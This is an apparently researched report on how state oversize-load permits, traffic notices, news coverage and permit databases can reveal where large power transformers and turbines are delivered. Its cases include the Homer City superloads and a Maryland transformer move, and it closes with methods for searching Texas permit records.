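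### An application, step by step

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, divide the process into contracting, application, scheduling and mobilization. The carrier first plans a route and chooses a trailer so it can quote a price. Once it has the contract, it applies for permits from the states, then from cities and counties. While the applications are being processed, it books escorts and utility crews. Finally, it brings the trailer to the cargo.

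States ask for different things, and lighter loads need less paperwork. For a large transformer, a demanding application would include most of these steps:

1. The carrier draws the load. Perkins Specialized Transportation Contracting's *The Challenges Faced Moving Dimensional and Heavy Shipments*, a presentation by a Minnesota carrier, lists what the drawing needs: anything that sticks out, the points that can bear weight, and the center of gravity. It describes the cargo in detail but need not show where the cargo is going.

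2. An axle diagram shows how the loaded vehicle will press on the road. Above 400,000 pounds, the Virginia Administrative Code's *Overload and Hauling Permits Regulation* (2023) requires the distance between all the axles and the size and spacing of the tires. The diagram gives the vehicle's weight and again no destination.

3. The applicant shows that the cargo is non-divisible. Under the federal definition, it is enough that taking it apart would need more than eight work hours with suitable equipment, and the Federal Highway Administration puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Washington State wants a sketch or photograph and an explanation, and Pennsylvania wants a letter from the manufacturer. These papers are the likeliest to identify the cargo as a transformer, and a manufacturer's letter would also show who made it.

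4. The applicant explains why the load has to go by road. WSDOT's *Superloads*, from Washington's transportation department, tells shippers to review rail and barge for all or part of the route. It also requires evidence of the purpose of the move, including, where appropriate, written certification from officials of a power facility that the move is necessary. Such a certificate could reveal which power company is involved.

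5. The carrier proposes a route. Virginia's travel plan for very large loads gives the origin and destination by mileage and nearby intersections, as in "one mile south of Route 2". That would usually be enough to find a substation on a map. Virginia asks only for the endpoints in Virginia, however, so for a transformer arriving from another state the "origin" may be the state line.

6. Someone drives the route. In Texas, a load over 20 feet wide, 18 feet 11 inches high or 125 feet long needs a physical inspection by a company representative, who must sign the result, according to TxDMV's *Route Inspections for Oversize/Overweight Permits*. The surveyor checks whether each overhead obstacle is the same height all the way across, whether traffic lights hang from wires or fixed arms, and what stands at the corners of each turn. Washington also warns carriers to examine every rail crossing,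 since a low trailer can get stuck on one. The survey shows the route in more detail than any other document, but may describe the cargo only by its outline.

7. Engineers analyze the bridges. Above 750,000 pounds, Virginia makes the applicant hire a licensed engineer to analyze every structure on the route, and it can demand the same for loads over 500,000 pounds. The engineer has to sign a nondisclosure form before the state releases its bridge plans and inspection reports. An analysis needs the trailer's dimensions, its weight and a list of bridges, which together give away much of the route even without an address.

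8. Cities and counties give their consent. Washington wants the name of each local road on the route and of the official who approved its use. Pennsylvania requires written permission from the cities along the way. The last few miles to a substation are often on local roads, so the local office nearest the site may hold its own copy of the route.

9. Utilities agree to help. Virginia can require a letter from every affected power, cable and telephone company, promising to accompany the load and lift its wires. Those companies need to know the route, the load's height and the approximate time.

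10. Police and escort drivers confirm their part, and the state sets the dates. On Virginia roads other than interstates, a load more than 16 feet wide needs two escort vehicles in front and two behind. Loads more than 14 feet 5 inches high also need a vehicle in front with a pole set three inches above the load, which strikes a low wire before the transformer does. Most single-trip permits in Virginia are valid for 13 days, so a permit usually gives a window for the move and not an exact day.

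The finished permit typically lists the vehicle's size and weight, the approved route and the dates. The supporting papers contain much of the information a monitor would need to identify the cargo as a transformer or work out who it is for. An outsider who obtained only the permit might learn just that a very heavy vehicle was going to a rural road junction.

The official weight is more reliable than most published figures for transformers, at least where someone verifies it. In the Washington move, the State Patrol weighed the truck to check it against the application.

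### How states define a superload

No national threshold defines a superload. NCHRP's *Advances in State DOT Superload Permit Processes and Practices* (2014) surveyed 18 states and found that Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin did not use the term. The table compares six states, with most figures taken from state rules and notices, including Alaska DOT&PF's *Superload Notice* and TxDMV's *Superheavy Single-Trip Permits*, which uses the term "superheavy". The Pennsylvania and North Carolina figures come from summaries by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025). North Carolina's figures and the Texas notice period date from 2024.

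| State | Weight above which a load is a superload | Main size thresholds | Notice the state asks for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 132,000 pounds | 15 feet wide | 10 working days | J. J. Keller |
| Washington | 200,000 pounds | 16 feet wide or high, load 125 feet long | 30 days | WSDOT |
| Pennsylvania | 201,000 pounds | 16 feet wide, 160 feet long | 3 weeks | J. J. Keller |
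| Alaska | 250,000 pounds | 18 feet wide or high, 150 feet long | 5 business days | Alaska DOT&PF |
| Virginia | Limit of an ordinary single-trip permit; above 250,000 pounds, the state may want a travel plan | For the travel plan: 18 feet wide, 16 feet high, 200 feet long | 10 working days | Virginia Administrative Code |
| Texas | 254,300 pounds, or 200,000 if the axles cover less than 95 feet | None | 6 to 8 weeks, unless a pre-approved route exists | TxDMV |

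A 100-ton transformer on a fairly light trailer would weigh over 300,000 pounds, which is above every weight in the table. A large power transformer that travels by road in these states is therefore almost certain to need an individual review. But a superload is not necessarily a large power transformer. A 54-ton grid transformer would probably also be a superload in North Carolina, though not in Texas, and the category includes plenty of other cargo. Washington has issued superload permits for a drill rig, an excavator and an Army tank.

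Superloads account for a small share of permits. Pennsylvania told the NCHRP team that it issued more than 475,000 permits a year, just over 1,200 of them for superloads. In 2018 Washington was issuing 600 to 700 superload permits a year, few enough for one person with access to them to read them all.

A journey across several states needs a permit from each. The haulage company HLI (2016) compares the states' rules to those of 48 separate countries, and warns that a carrier may have to change trailer types at a state border. The National Academies followed a 105,000-pound cargo from Houston toward the oil fields of Alberta. It weighed 218,000 pounds on its trailer, which made it a superload in Kansas, Colorado and Montana but not in the other four states it crossed. The carrier drove nearly 2,370 miles to the Canadian border instead of about 1,920, mostly to avoid low or weak bridges.

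The route included one mile in Nebraska to avoid an overpass in Wyoming. That mile needed its own $25 permit and two police escorts. Someone who saw only the Nebraska permit would learn almost nothing about where the cargo was going. To find the site, they would need the permit from the last state on the route.

### Sixty hours to go 43 miles

The 2015 Perkins conference presentation includes a rare breakdown of the work behind one transformer move. Before loading, the company spent 200 hours on engineering support, 400 on planning, 140 on field surveys and 180 on preparing and assembling the equipment. Even the empty trailer needed five permits from the state, counties and cities for its 24-mile night trip to the transformer. An outside engineering firm had to evaluate two bridges.

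Eight people then spent 80 hours loading the transformer and tying it down. The loaded journey of 43 miles took 60 hours, an average of about 0.7 miles per hour including stops. A crew of ten, four state patrol escorts and crews from three utilities traveled with it. Workers had to move a guardrail, six signs and a power pole. Unloading took 100 hours, and so did the trip back, which needed the same permits and support.

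The empty trips matter to anyone who counts permits. This one delivery involved three permitted journeys, and only one of them carried a transformer.

### A town that changed the route

In the summer of 2010, the carrier Miller Transfer took on what it expected to be a routine job in northern Virginia, moving a transformer and a reactor (a large coil that helps control voltage on long power lines) from a rail yard in Berryville to a substation at Purcellville. They weighed 198,000 and 255,000 pounds. On their trailers they were more than 200 feet long and about 17 feet high.

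Miller Transfer found two possible routes, and the state approved the easier one. The town of Purcellville objected because it did not want two separate disruptions, or any during the day. It asked for both pieces to come through together on a Sunday evening, by the other route. The state would normally have refused weekend travel and such a large convoy, but it agreed to the town's request, which made the journey 28 miles instead of a possible 15.

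Shiffler says the convoy went through the town because Purcellville wanted it to. Loudoun County Traffic (2010), a local news site, reported that the convoy could not use the bypass because of overhead obstructions. Both may be true, since the obstructions could have ruled out the bypass for loads this tall but left another route around the town.

The convoy grew to 31 vehicles. Eleven were bucket trucks that leapfrogged one another to lift wires so that the load could keep moving. Six state troopers and four town police officers escorted the convoy, which left at 2 p.m. and reached the substation at about 9 p.m.

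The town's intervention changed the route, the day and the number of trips, but not the destination. This is reassuring for anyone monitoring applications, because an early one can give the correct site even if nearly every other detail of the journey is wrong.

### How early the paperwork begins

The table shows only the notice periods that states ask for, and the preparation takes longer. Perkins gave averages of four to six weeks for route surveys, followed by eight to twelve weeks for bridge analysis, or roughly three to four months in total.

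A delivery to Seattle described by Construction Equipment Guide (2023) took nearly six months to plan. The carrier, NessCampbell, had to cross a county-controlled bridge in Kelso, Washington, and with less than a month and a half to go, it still needed an outside engineer to analyze the bridge. Most of the firms it approached were too busy, and it hired the fourth. Two weeks into the work, the county lowered the bridge's rating. The engineer had to reconsider the result with the county, but the bridge still passed.

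Carriers can reduce that risk by asking early. Indiana offers a preapproval for loads over 200,000 pounds when the start date is unknown or when several identical loads will use the same route, according to J. J. Keller (2025). State engineers can then check the bridges before a date is set. In 2026, shippers were advised to file trial applications up to a year ahead. That would leave time to change the trailer, the port or perhaps even the transformer's design if the proposed weight and route seemed unlikely to be approved.

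A trial application could therefore be the earliest sign of a road move, months before the transformer leaves the factory. It would also be less reliable than a permit, partly because weights change. *The path of a transformer*, in Project Cargo Journal, reports that a transformer bound for Central Point, Oregon, proved heavier than planned. Virginia also lets applicants request evaluations of several routes or vehicles for the same load, so three applications might all refer to one transformer.

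## What is announced or seen when a transformer moves by road?

Most of the paperwork for a heavy move goes to officials and contractors, but anyone along the route can see the move. Transport departments often warn drivers, local newsrooms repeat the warnings, the companies involved post updates, and bystanders film the load as it passes. A researcher can collect all of this without requesting records.

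### Why officials publish

Moves are announced mainly for road safety. WPXI's *Mega load trucks expected to disrupt traffic begin traveling on Wednesday* (2026) reports that no cars could pass one convoy in western Pennsylvania, and that its crossing would close a river bridge to eastbound traffic from 7 p.m. to midnight. State police would drive ahead to look for hazards and behind to report damage. A driver who met such a convoy without warning could be stuck for hours, and the delay would be more serious for an ambulance crew. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a series of turbine moves in which local authorities received constant schedule updates so they could respond to an emergency.

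Some maneuvers are dangerous. In February 2023, PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transportation department, warned drivers around Clearfield that a load of wind turbine equipment would travel the wrong way at a bypass. Moves can also affect people who aren't on the road. *Overnight transformer move made without a hitch* (Kuiper, 2018) describes how several customers temporarily lost power when crews had to take down power lines so the Omaha Public Power District could move a spare transformer out of a rural Nebraska county.

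Long routes also involve many local governments. In 2017 the Kentucky carrier Edwards Moving and Rigging took on the job of hauling three gas turbines 260 miles from Schenectady, New York, to Jessup, Pennsylvania. According to Crane Briefing's *Edwards navigates nature in turbine transport* (2018), the company needed the cooperation of about 20 local jurisdictions. With that many offices involved, a move is hard to keep secret even if nobody issues a notice.

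Drivers need to know which road the load will take, when, and how to get around it. A traffic notice can give these details precisely but describe the cargo only vaguely, because drivers don't need to know what is on the trailer or who ordered it.

### The Homer City superloads

Homer City, east of Pittsburgh, had a large coal-fired power plant until 2023. Developers are replacing it with a gas-fired plant of more than 4 gigawatts, beside a planned data center campus. In September 2026 Edwards began hauling equipment to the site from the Armstrong Terminal, on the river at Schenley.

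The outline of the operation was public 12 days before the planned start. *More Information Released on Deliveries to Be Made to Homer City* (2026), from the local radio station WDAD, listed three phases: September 14 to October 16, November 5 until just before Thanksgiving, and a last one starting January 4. Edwards would move 20 pieces in the first phase. Bucket trucks would lift wires, traffic signals and trees out of the way, and crews would lay temporary bridges over weak ones. The report described the cargo only as "massive generating equipment." It also gave the starting point as Sewickley, probably because someone misheard "Schenley," which is a different town on a different river.

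WPXI's *Engineer explains how months-long data center delivery could impact traffic* (2026) followed on September 7. More than 50 trucks would make the trip, some 206 feet long and 17 feet wide. They would leave after 8 a.m. to avoid school buses and stay off the road on two Saturdays because of parades and fall festivals. The carrier's engineer said his company had been working with PennDOT and outside bridge engineers for seven or eight months, so state officials knew about the moves by about February, long before local drivers had a timetable.

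The timetable soon slipped. Edwards postponed the first load twice, by a day each time, to make sure that the permits and the route were ready, according to WDAD's *Homer City Generation "Superload" to Start Wednesday Morning* (2026). The convoy was 205 feet long and weighed up to 381 tons. It left on September 16, and the published plan for the trip was as follows:

1. At 9 a.m. the convoy leaves Schenley and takes Route 66 south through Leechburg and Apollo to Delmont.
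2. It turns east on Route 22 and pulls off at a staging area near Blairsville, where the crew installs more equipment for the rest of the trip.
3. At 7 p.m. it crosses the Conemaugh River, then stops for the night.
4. At 9 the next morning it takes Campbells Mill Road and Blacklick Road to the plant.

The plant is about 27 miles from Schenley in a straight line, but the route is roughly twice as long. Someone watching on Route 66 would have seen the load heading south, although its destination was mostly to the east.

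PennDOT's notice for the third load was even more detailed. According to WPXI's *Another superload scheduled to roll through several local counties* (2026), the notice named the carrier, terminal and destination, but not the cargo. It also listed the roads, starting times and detours, and mentioned the police escort and bucket trucks. PennDOT issued it six days before the move and included 12 tentative dates for later moves.

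The notice would have revealed the site even without naming the destination. The closures on the second morning were on two minor roads, Campbells Mill Road and Blacklick Road, and WDAD's *Second "Superload" to Finish Run Today* (2026) reported that the load would turn from there onto Power Plant Road. A convoy this size on a highway could be going almost anywhere, but it has few reasons to close a minor road unless its destination is nearby. The detours for the last few miles may therefore be the most useful part of a notice for a monitor.

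The dates are less dependable. The first phase was supposed to end on October 16, but WDAD's *Superload Deliveries Resume Today* (2026) reported a new round that would run from October 19 to November 5, mostly during a planned break. It also included single-day trips that would slow traffic without closing any roads. Some days had two deliveries. On October 21, one load was due to finish its second day of travel while a smaller one left Schenley and made the whole trip in a day, according to WDAD's *Two Superloads on the Road Today for Homer City Energy Campus* (2026). Counting the dates in PennDOT's notices therefore would not give the number of deliveries.

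### What was on the trailers

At least some of the loads were gas turbines. WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026) reports that the first two of the plant's seven GE Vernova turbines had reached the site by water and road by mid-November. Seven turbines cannot account for all of the more than 50 truckloads. The others probably included generators and smaller parts, but neither station itemized them or mentioned a transformer. The plant will need step-up transformers to send out its power, so some could be among the later loads or could arrive another way.

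Published weights are easy to misread because they may include the trailer and trucks as well as the cargo. WPXI's *Onlookers gather in Delmont to watch first massive superload truck pass through* (2026) described "more than 380 tons of equipment," as if that were all cargo. The carrier's engineer had said the cargo ranged from 238,000 to 440,000, without giving a unit. He must have meant pounds, because 440,000 kilograms is 485 tons, more than the whole convoy. So the heaviest piece weighed 220 tons, and the 380-ton figure almost certainly included the trailer and trucks. That makes the convoy about 1.7 times as heavy as its cargo, which fits the ratios of 1.6 to 2.2 in other moves.

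The cargo weighed between 119 and 220 tons, a range that includes many large power transformers. The turbines that Edwards hauled to Jessup were more than 16 feet wide and 16 feet tall, and each weighed 375,000 pounds, or about 188 tons, almost the same as the 185-ton transformer that went to the Texas data center. An observer who knew only a load's weight and rough size could not tell a turbine from a transformer. A clear photograph might show which it was if the cargo was uncovered.

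News headlines don't reliably identify a load's destination either. WPXI's September 7 headline called the operation a "data center delivery," although the turbines were for the power plant.

### What was already public

The data center plan was public by April 2, 2025, more than 17 months before the first superload. On that day the developer and its contractor announced a campus to support AI and high-performance computing, according to GE Vernova's *Homer City Redevelopment and Kiewit announce country's largest natural gas-powered data center* (2025). The press release gave the capacity (up to 4.5 gigawatts), the number of turbines, and the year turbine deliveries would begin (2026).

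Power Technology later reported that the project would reuse the old plant's substations and its transmission lines to two regional grids. In July, Offshore Source (2026) reposted a company statement that work had begun on a building for gas-insulated switchgear, a compact type of high-voltage switching equipment. This was better evidence of new grid equipment than any of the convoys. According to a local opposition group's fact sheet, Concerned Residents of Western PA's *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026), Amazon confirmed in August 2026 that it was interested. In October the county accepted a data center plan for a review that should end on January 12, 2027. The plan covers 36 data centers, all for Amazon, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026).

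The notices therefore confirmed a known site rather than revealing a new one. They still helped track progress, because anyone who knew the plan called for seven turbines could compare the deliveries with it. The first turbine was on its foundation by October 22. Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Seeks Federal Loan Guarantee; 2 of 7 Gas Turbines Set* (2026) reports that the second was in place by November 17 and that the company was aiming for first power in early 2028. Each turbine represents about 630 megawatts of the planned capacity, so the number on site roughly limits how much of the plant could start up soon.

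### A transformer with no destination

Clark (2026), in *560,500-pound transformer could slow Harford County traffic Monday*, reported that Maryland's State Highway Administration had announced the move on Saturday, August 29. Officials said the transformer would pass through Baltimore and Harford counties and be in Harford on Monday night, but they gave no route or arrival time. Clark names no destination or owner.

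This is almost the reverse of the Pennsylvania notice. A monitor would know at once that a very large transformer was being moved, but would have to search two counties for the site. The site might be in neither, since Harford County borders Pennsylvania.

It is unclear whether the load was for the Crane plant. The plant had received a transformer of similar weight two weeks earlier and had three on order, but Harford County is not on the most direct road there from Baltimore, and many other transformers are about as heavy. The transformer's weight is also uncertain. If 560,500 pounds was the weight of the whole vehicle, as the 381 tons at Homer City was, the transformer probably weighed between 125 and 175 tons.

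### What the announcements disclose

The table compares three announcements about Homer City with the Maryland notice and the Omaha utility's account of its own move.

| Move | Cargo | Weight | Origin | Destination | Route | Warning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homer City, first load | Power plant equipment | Up to 381 tons, whole convoy | Schenley | Power plant | Named roads | 1 day for the final date | WDAD |
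| Homer City, third load | Not given | Not given | Armstrong Terminal, Schenley | Power plant | Named roads and detours | 6 days | WPXI |
| Homer City, October 21 | "Items" | Not given | Schenley, and an overnight stop near Blairsville | Energy campus | Named roads for the last leg | Under 3 hours | WDAD |
| Maryland | Transformer | 280 tons | Not given | Not given | Two counties | 2 days | Clark |
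| Omaha, 2018 | Transformer | Nearly 500 tons, loaded trailer | Utility's service center | A substation in northwest Omaha | One main road | None; published the day after | Kuiper |

None of the five cases names a substation for a data center. The two that identify a transformer are also the vaguest about its destination. Five cases are too few to show a pattern, but if there is one, it could be because a utility or a state does not want to publish the exact location of important grid equipment.

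A few days' notice is enough for drivers, and for a researcher who wants to send an observer. It is little use for detecting a new site early, because by then the transformer's foundation must be ready or nearly ready, and satellite images could have shown the construction months before.

In 2024 Ohio's transportation department also published day-by-day routes for a series of superloads from the Ohio River to Intel's chip factory in New Albany, near Columbus. One load, a "cold box" used to separate the gases in air, weighed about 916,000 pounds. Intel had announced the factory in January 2022, so here too the site was already well known.

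### Company posts and bystanders

Unlike the traffic notices, the Omaha post gives the purpose of the move. The utility explained that the transformer would add capacity to a substation in the west of the city, mainly to bring in power from wind farms. It also said that route planning had begun in October, seven months before the move. A public utility has customers to keep informed and some pride in a difficult job, which are reasons to post that a private developer does not have if it wants to keep its plans quiet.

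Bystanders' sightings can reveal a route that wasn't published. In Delmont, a couple who waited more than an hour for the first Homer City load told WPXI that they had tracked it for most of the day. The station showed the convoy live at about 5:30 p.m. and published photographs of an earlier turn. Each of the heaviest loads also spent a night parked in public view near Route 119. In Omaha, people from a nearby office walked over to photograph the transformer during the day, before it left at 10 p.m. A few time-stamped photographs like these would show the direction of travel, and the last one might show the site.

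Reports of sightings can also give the wrong destination. My Hometown Today, a local news site, followed a 187-ton GE turbine across southern New York and reported that it was going to Carbondale, Pennsylvania. The weight matches the turbines that Edwards hauled to the plant in Jessup, less than 10 miles from Carbondale, so this was probably one of them. If so, a researcher who relied on the report would have started looking in the wrong town.

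Pictures need checking as well. Clark's article on the Maryland transformer has an image of a huge transformer on a trailer at night, with escort vehicles and a patrol car, but it is not evidence of what the load or the trailer looked like. The article came out two days before the move, and the caption calls the image a "News Graphic." The image's hidden description ends with instructions about style and lighting, like a prompt for an AI image generator.

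### Which moves go unannounced

Announced moves are not a representative sample. Pennsylvania issues about 1,200 superload permits a year, or about 23 a week, and few of those loads can have received as much coverage as the Homer City convoys. Those convoys blocked the same busy highways for weeks, and their destination was a $10 billion project that already had organized opponents. A transformer unloaded from a train a few miles from its site and moved at night on a rural road might get a brief announcement, or none.

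The search method adds another bias. A search for "transformer" will find the Maryland notice but miss PennDOT's, which doesn't name the cargo, and a search for data centers will find mainly projects that are already well known. Published notices therefore cannot show how many large power transformers travel by road or what share go to data centers, and the lack of a notice is very weak evidence that nothing moved.

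## Can permit records show where transformers are going?

A transformer needs a permit even when it moves at night on a rural road, so permit records should cover many moves that the news misses. States can keep these records for years. In *Quantify Bridge and Pavement Consumption Due to Permitted Overweight Vehicles*, Inoue, Prozzi and colleagues (2026) used a state database that goes back to 2012 to measure the wear that overweight trucks cause in Texas. But many records give the destination only as a town, a state line or the last junction on a state highway, which can be miles from the substation.

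### What a record contains

Middleton, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Accommodating Oversize and Overweight Loads*, give an unusually full account of one permit database. Texas supplied them with its oversize and overweight permits for fiscal years 2004 to 2009, about 3.1 million in all. Each record had 128 fields, and these would be the most useful for finding a transformer:

- a description of the load, in up to 50 characters
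- the overall width, height, length and weight
- the weight on each axle, the tires, and the distances between axles
- the start and end of the route, in up to 30 characters each
- the route itself, in up to 255 characters
- the first and last dates of the permit

None of the listed fields identifies the cargo's owner or the customer. Texas has since moved to a system called TxPROS, which also stores the permit holder's name, the type of commodity and the counties where the permit is valid. For a transformer, the permit holder would normally be the carrier, so even the newer records might not connect a load to a utility or a data center developer.

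The old format worked poorly for very heavy loads. It had room for 25 axles, while the trailer in the 2018 Washington move probably had 24 rows of axles, not counting those on the trucks. Some of the Texas route descriptions break off partway, apparently because the field was full. One refers to attached sheets, which an outsider who received only the database would not have.

### Fifty state systems

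The US has no national register of these permits, because each state issues its own, even for interstate highways. *Transportation Safety* (2015), a report by the federal audit office GAO, gives each state's count of overweight permits for 2013. The counts add up to about 4.4 million, although ten states gave only a combined total for oversize and overweight permits, and Hawaii had no data. Delaware reported 133,074 and Florida 28,413. Delaware is unlikely to have nearly five times as much heavy freight as Florida, so the two states probably counted different things. GAO found that Wisconsin had 28 types of permit, and TxPROS sorts Texas permits into 35.

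A transformer that crosses three states by road leaves three records in three formats. A researcher could try to match them by date, load size and the highway at each border. A Texas permit that ends where Interstate 10 meets the Louisiana line should match a Louisiana permit that begins there at about the same time. Width is probably more reliable for matching than gross weight, which changes if the carrier switches trailers at the border.

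Local roads are a bigger problem, because new substations are often on them. The Texas permits in the study covered only state highways, and a carrier that needed a county road had to get a separate permit from the county. Wisconsin's single-trip overweight permits also did not cover travel off state highways and interstates, according to a 2006 presentation by the state's transportation department.

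More than 200 villages, cities, townships and counties in Illinois, Michigan, Wisconsin and Indiana have joined a shared permit system called Oxcart, according to the mapping software company Esri. The system isn't necessarily public, so an outsider might still have to ask each local government for its permits. But the records should share a format, which would save a lot of work.

### From typed text to maps

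Staff had typed the Texas routes as free text, so Middleton and colleagues spent much of their effort cleaning the data. Dallas appeared as "DA;;AS" and Houston as "HOUST6ON CIT." Some entries listed the route's end as "VARIES." Another entry was "UNCERTAIN," which may have meant that the location was unknown or may have referred to the town of Uncertain, Texas.

One of their examples shows how the mapping worked. The permit was for a trip from Fort Worth to the Houston area:

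1. The typed description started at the junction of Everman Parkway and Interstate 35W. It followed I-20 east, I-45 south, the northern part of Loop 610 and I-10 east, and ended at Sheldon Road.
2. A program rewrote the highway names in a standard form, so that "IH10" became "IH0010," and removed notes such as "Not lowboy," which concerned the trailer.
3. A second program turned the description into a list of places where one highway meets the next: I-35W and I-20, I-20 and I-45, I-45 and Loop 610, Loop 610 and I-10.
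4. Mapping software then drew the shortest path along the state highway network between each pair of junctions.

The list in step 3 no longer includes Everman Parkway and Sheldon Road, which are not state highways. Those names were the best clues to where the load started and finished, though their loss hardly matters to an engineer measuring heavy traffic on I-45. Anyone tracking transformers should therefore work from the original text and use the finished map only to find the relevant entries.

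The team produced usable routes for 1.46 million permits, or 48 percent of the total. Many of the rest never had a route, because Texas also sells annual permits for vehicles such as cranes. The programs handled about 56 percent of the permits that had a valid route description. They failed on unfamiliar punctuation, on roads missing from the state's list, and on spur roads that shared a number. The team also standardized the start and end points for 1.2 million permits. Most of these points were cities, but trips that crossed the state border started or ended where the highway met the state line.

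West Virginia's records were easier to map, at least in a short test. In *Methodology to Map Routes from Truck Permit Database*, Dayan, Nichols and colleagues (2014) matched archived permits to the state's linear referencing system, which identifies a place by its road and its distance along that road. Their automated procedure mapped 91.4 percent of the July 2011 permits that contained route data. The comparable figure for Texas is 56 percent, which also excludes permits with no route. A distance along a road can in principle be far more exact than a city name, but only if the permit names the place where the load left the highway.

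Coley, Titi and Latifi (2016), in *Mapping Overweight Vehicle Permits for Pavement Engineering Applications*, used similar text-processing scripts on six years of single-trip overweight permits from Wisconsin and two years from Iowa. They could analyze origins and destinations and find the permits for trips that used a given stretch of road. Wisconsin then commissioned software for its own staff. Titi, Coley and colleagues (2019), in *Research Pays Off*, describe a tool that draws past routes from the state's database, partly to help officials assess new applications.

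*Freight Operations & Permitting Services*, slides from Colorado's transportation department, includes maps of all single-trip routes for 2016, 2017 and 2018, and a separate map of the 2018 superloads, which are over 500,000 pounds. The superload map would miss some large power transformers. In the moves described earlier, the loaded vehicle weighed 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as its cargo, so a 100-ton transformer and its trailer would together weigh 320,000 to 440,000 pounds. Colorado puts loads of 200,000 to 500,000 pounds in a different category, so a monitor would need both maps. The 185-ton transformer for the Texas data center would have been over 500,000 pounds at any of those ratios.

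All these projects served road engineering and planning, and none was a search for substations. Inoue and colleagues left out the heaviest class of permit because each of those loads gets its own route evaluation. A utility analyst, a journalist or an intelligence agency may have used permits to look for substations without publishing the method. The mapping studies suggest this is feasible, since a search for transformers needs far fewer records than a map of all heavy traffic, and a person could check each one by hand.

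### Searching a year of Texas permits

Texas issued an average of about 180,000 oversize and overweight permits a quarter between fiscal 2021 and early fiscal 2025, based on TxDMV's *Oversize/Overweight Permits Issued by Quarter* (2025). For calendar 2023, the counts that Inoue and colleagues give for each permit type add up to about 739,000. A search of that year's records might go like this:

1. **Keep only the super-heavy permits.** These are for vehicles above the state's superload threshold, usually 254,300 pounds. Texas issued 1,020 of them in 2023, or about one in every 720 permits. This single step removes 88,284 permits for manufactured homes and 470,039 general permits.

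2. **Raise the weight limit.** A vehicle just over 254,300 pounds is probably carrying 58 to 79 tons, which is too little for a large power transformer. A new limit of 300,000 pounds would remove such loads and should keep nearly all transformers of 100 tons or more.

3. **Read the load descriptions.** At a minute each, even all 1,020 would take only 17 hours, so there is no need to rely on a search for the word "transformer." Someone reading the list could also catch "XFMR," a common abbreviation, and set aside vague entries such as "electrical equipment" for a closer look.

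4. **Compare the trailers.** Axle weights and spacings can show whether a load used a long platform trailer or two groups of axles with a gap between them. This would help with the vague entries, but not conclusively, because gas turbines and other heavy machines use the same equipment.

5. **Group the remaining permits by destination.** Several similar loads to one small town within a few months suggest a project with several transformers. The seven 335-ton transformers that went to Medicine Bow, Wyoming, should form a very clear group. A replacement at an old substation is more likely to be a single delivery.

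6. **Look for the last junction.** The typed route may give a road name or a distance, as in one Texas description that starts "2 miles east of SH 326." With that, the researcher can look along nearby power lines on a map or satellite image.

The grouping works only after the earlier steps. In the older Texas data, 1.2 million permits shared about 148,000 pairs of start and end points, or roughly eight permits per pair, so repeated trips are normal in the full database. They are notable when the loads are very heavy and appear to be transformers.

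Judging by the mapping studies, nobody has published how many of the 1,020 were transformers. Middleton and colleagues searched load descriptions for "transformer," but they put the results in broad categories with bulldozers, boilers and concrete. NCHRP lists transformers among typical superloads, alongside concrete bridge girders, presses for car factories and wind turbine parts. Texas also has a large oil and gas industry with its own heavy equipment. Transformers are probably a minority of the list.

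The number of super-heavy permits is a poor guide to data center construction. Texas issued 842 in 2018, 1,819 in 2019 and 920 in 2022. The peak came before the current AI data center boom, and a large wind farm or refinery project could easily hide any increase from data centers.

Even a good search will leave some destinations unresolved. A sample permit in the Texas study, for a 92,000-pound vehicle, ends at "NM line." A Texas permit for a transformer bound for New Mexico could end the same way, and the researcher would then need New Mexico's permit. For a load staying in Texas, the record might give only the nearest city, which around Dallas or Houston would leave a very large area to search.

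The same records would probably be more useful for tracing deliveries to a known substation than for finding a new one. If satellite images showed a new substation next to a building site, a researcher could look for very heavy loads that left the state highway at the nearest junction. Texas designed TxPROS to let its own staff list permits by road segment, bridge, county or city, so an official could run much of this search without new software. The researcher would already know where the local road led, so its absence from the permit would not matter.

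### A turbine blade on a paper permit

The researcher also has to rely on the permit's load description, which can be wrong. On July 8, 2025, a truck carrying a wind turbine blade got stuck on a 90-degree curve in Bradenville, Pennsylvania, and the blade went about a foot through the wall of an auto shop. Himler (2025), in *Windmill turbine blade accident prompts closer review of large loads*, reported that PennDOT found the permit application had described the load as a "paper machine roll."

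The permit application listed the load's length as 159 feet 4 inches. Anything over 160 feet would have been a superload, and PennDOT said the actual load appeared to be longer than stated. An outside firm had applied for the permit on the trucking company's behalf and chosen the route itself. The state's automated system found no restrictions for a load of the stated size and issued the permit. The system would have avoided the curve if the firm had used it to choose the route.

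The misdescription may have been a mistake, such as an employee reusing an old application. The firm declined to comment, and the trucking company did not immediately respond. Either way, someone searching the permits for wind turbine blades would have missed this one, and PennDOT might never have noticed the discrepancy if the truck had made the turn.

A large power transformer would be harder to get through the same gap. Pennsylvania never issues superload permits automatically, and its central permit office and every district on the route review each application. A 100-ton transformer on its trailer would be far over the state's 201,000-pound threshold, so an applicant would have to understate the weight by roughly 37 to 54 percent to avoid the review. That would endanger bridges and the crew, and police could discover it with portable scales. It seems more plausible that an applicant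 would give the true weight but misname the cargo, because engineers can judge whether a bridge will hold 400,000 pounds without knowing what the cargo is. Even so, Pennsylvania's request for a manufacturer's letter might expose the lie.

Vague descriptions are probably more common than false ones, and applicants can write them without meaning to deceive. Middleton and colleagues point out that the Texas permit office knew only what applicants told it, and that some of this information was likely to be inaccurate, incomplete or missing. Traffic counters could not supply the missing details, because the state's equipment sorted vehicles into standard classes of up to seven axles and recorded many heavier vehicles as "unclassified."

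In the Pennsylvania case, PennDOT could say that the blade's route began at the intersection of Route 160 and Pensacola Road, southwest of Ebensburg, which gives a monitor a much more exact location than a city name. But the blade was going to Iowa, and Pennsylvania's record could be equally exact about the destination only if the trip had ended in Pennsylvania.

### How an outsider gets the records

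The easiest records to get are those that a government already publishes. City of New York's *Over Dimensional Vehicle Permits (ODVP)* (2018) is a public dataset with one row per permit, drawn from the web application trucking companies use to request daily permits. The city published it in December 2018 and was still updating it in January 2026, which shows that a busy permit office can publish its records routinely. The dataset covers only the city's own permits, so a transformer going elsewhere in New York State might never appear in it.

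Researchers have also obtained state data by working with the agencies. The Texas transportation department sponsored both Texas studies, and Coley, Titi and Latifi thank Wisconsin officials for helping them acquire and interpret the permits. Someone without those ties who wants to find substations cannot count on the same help.

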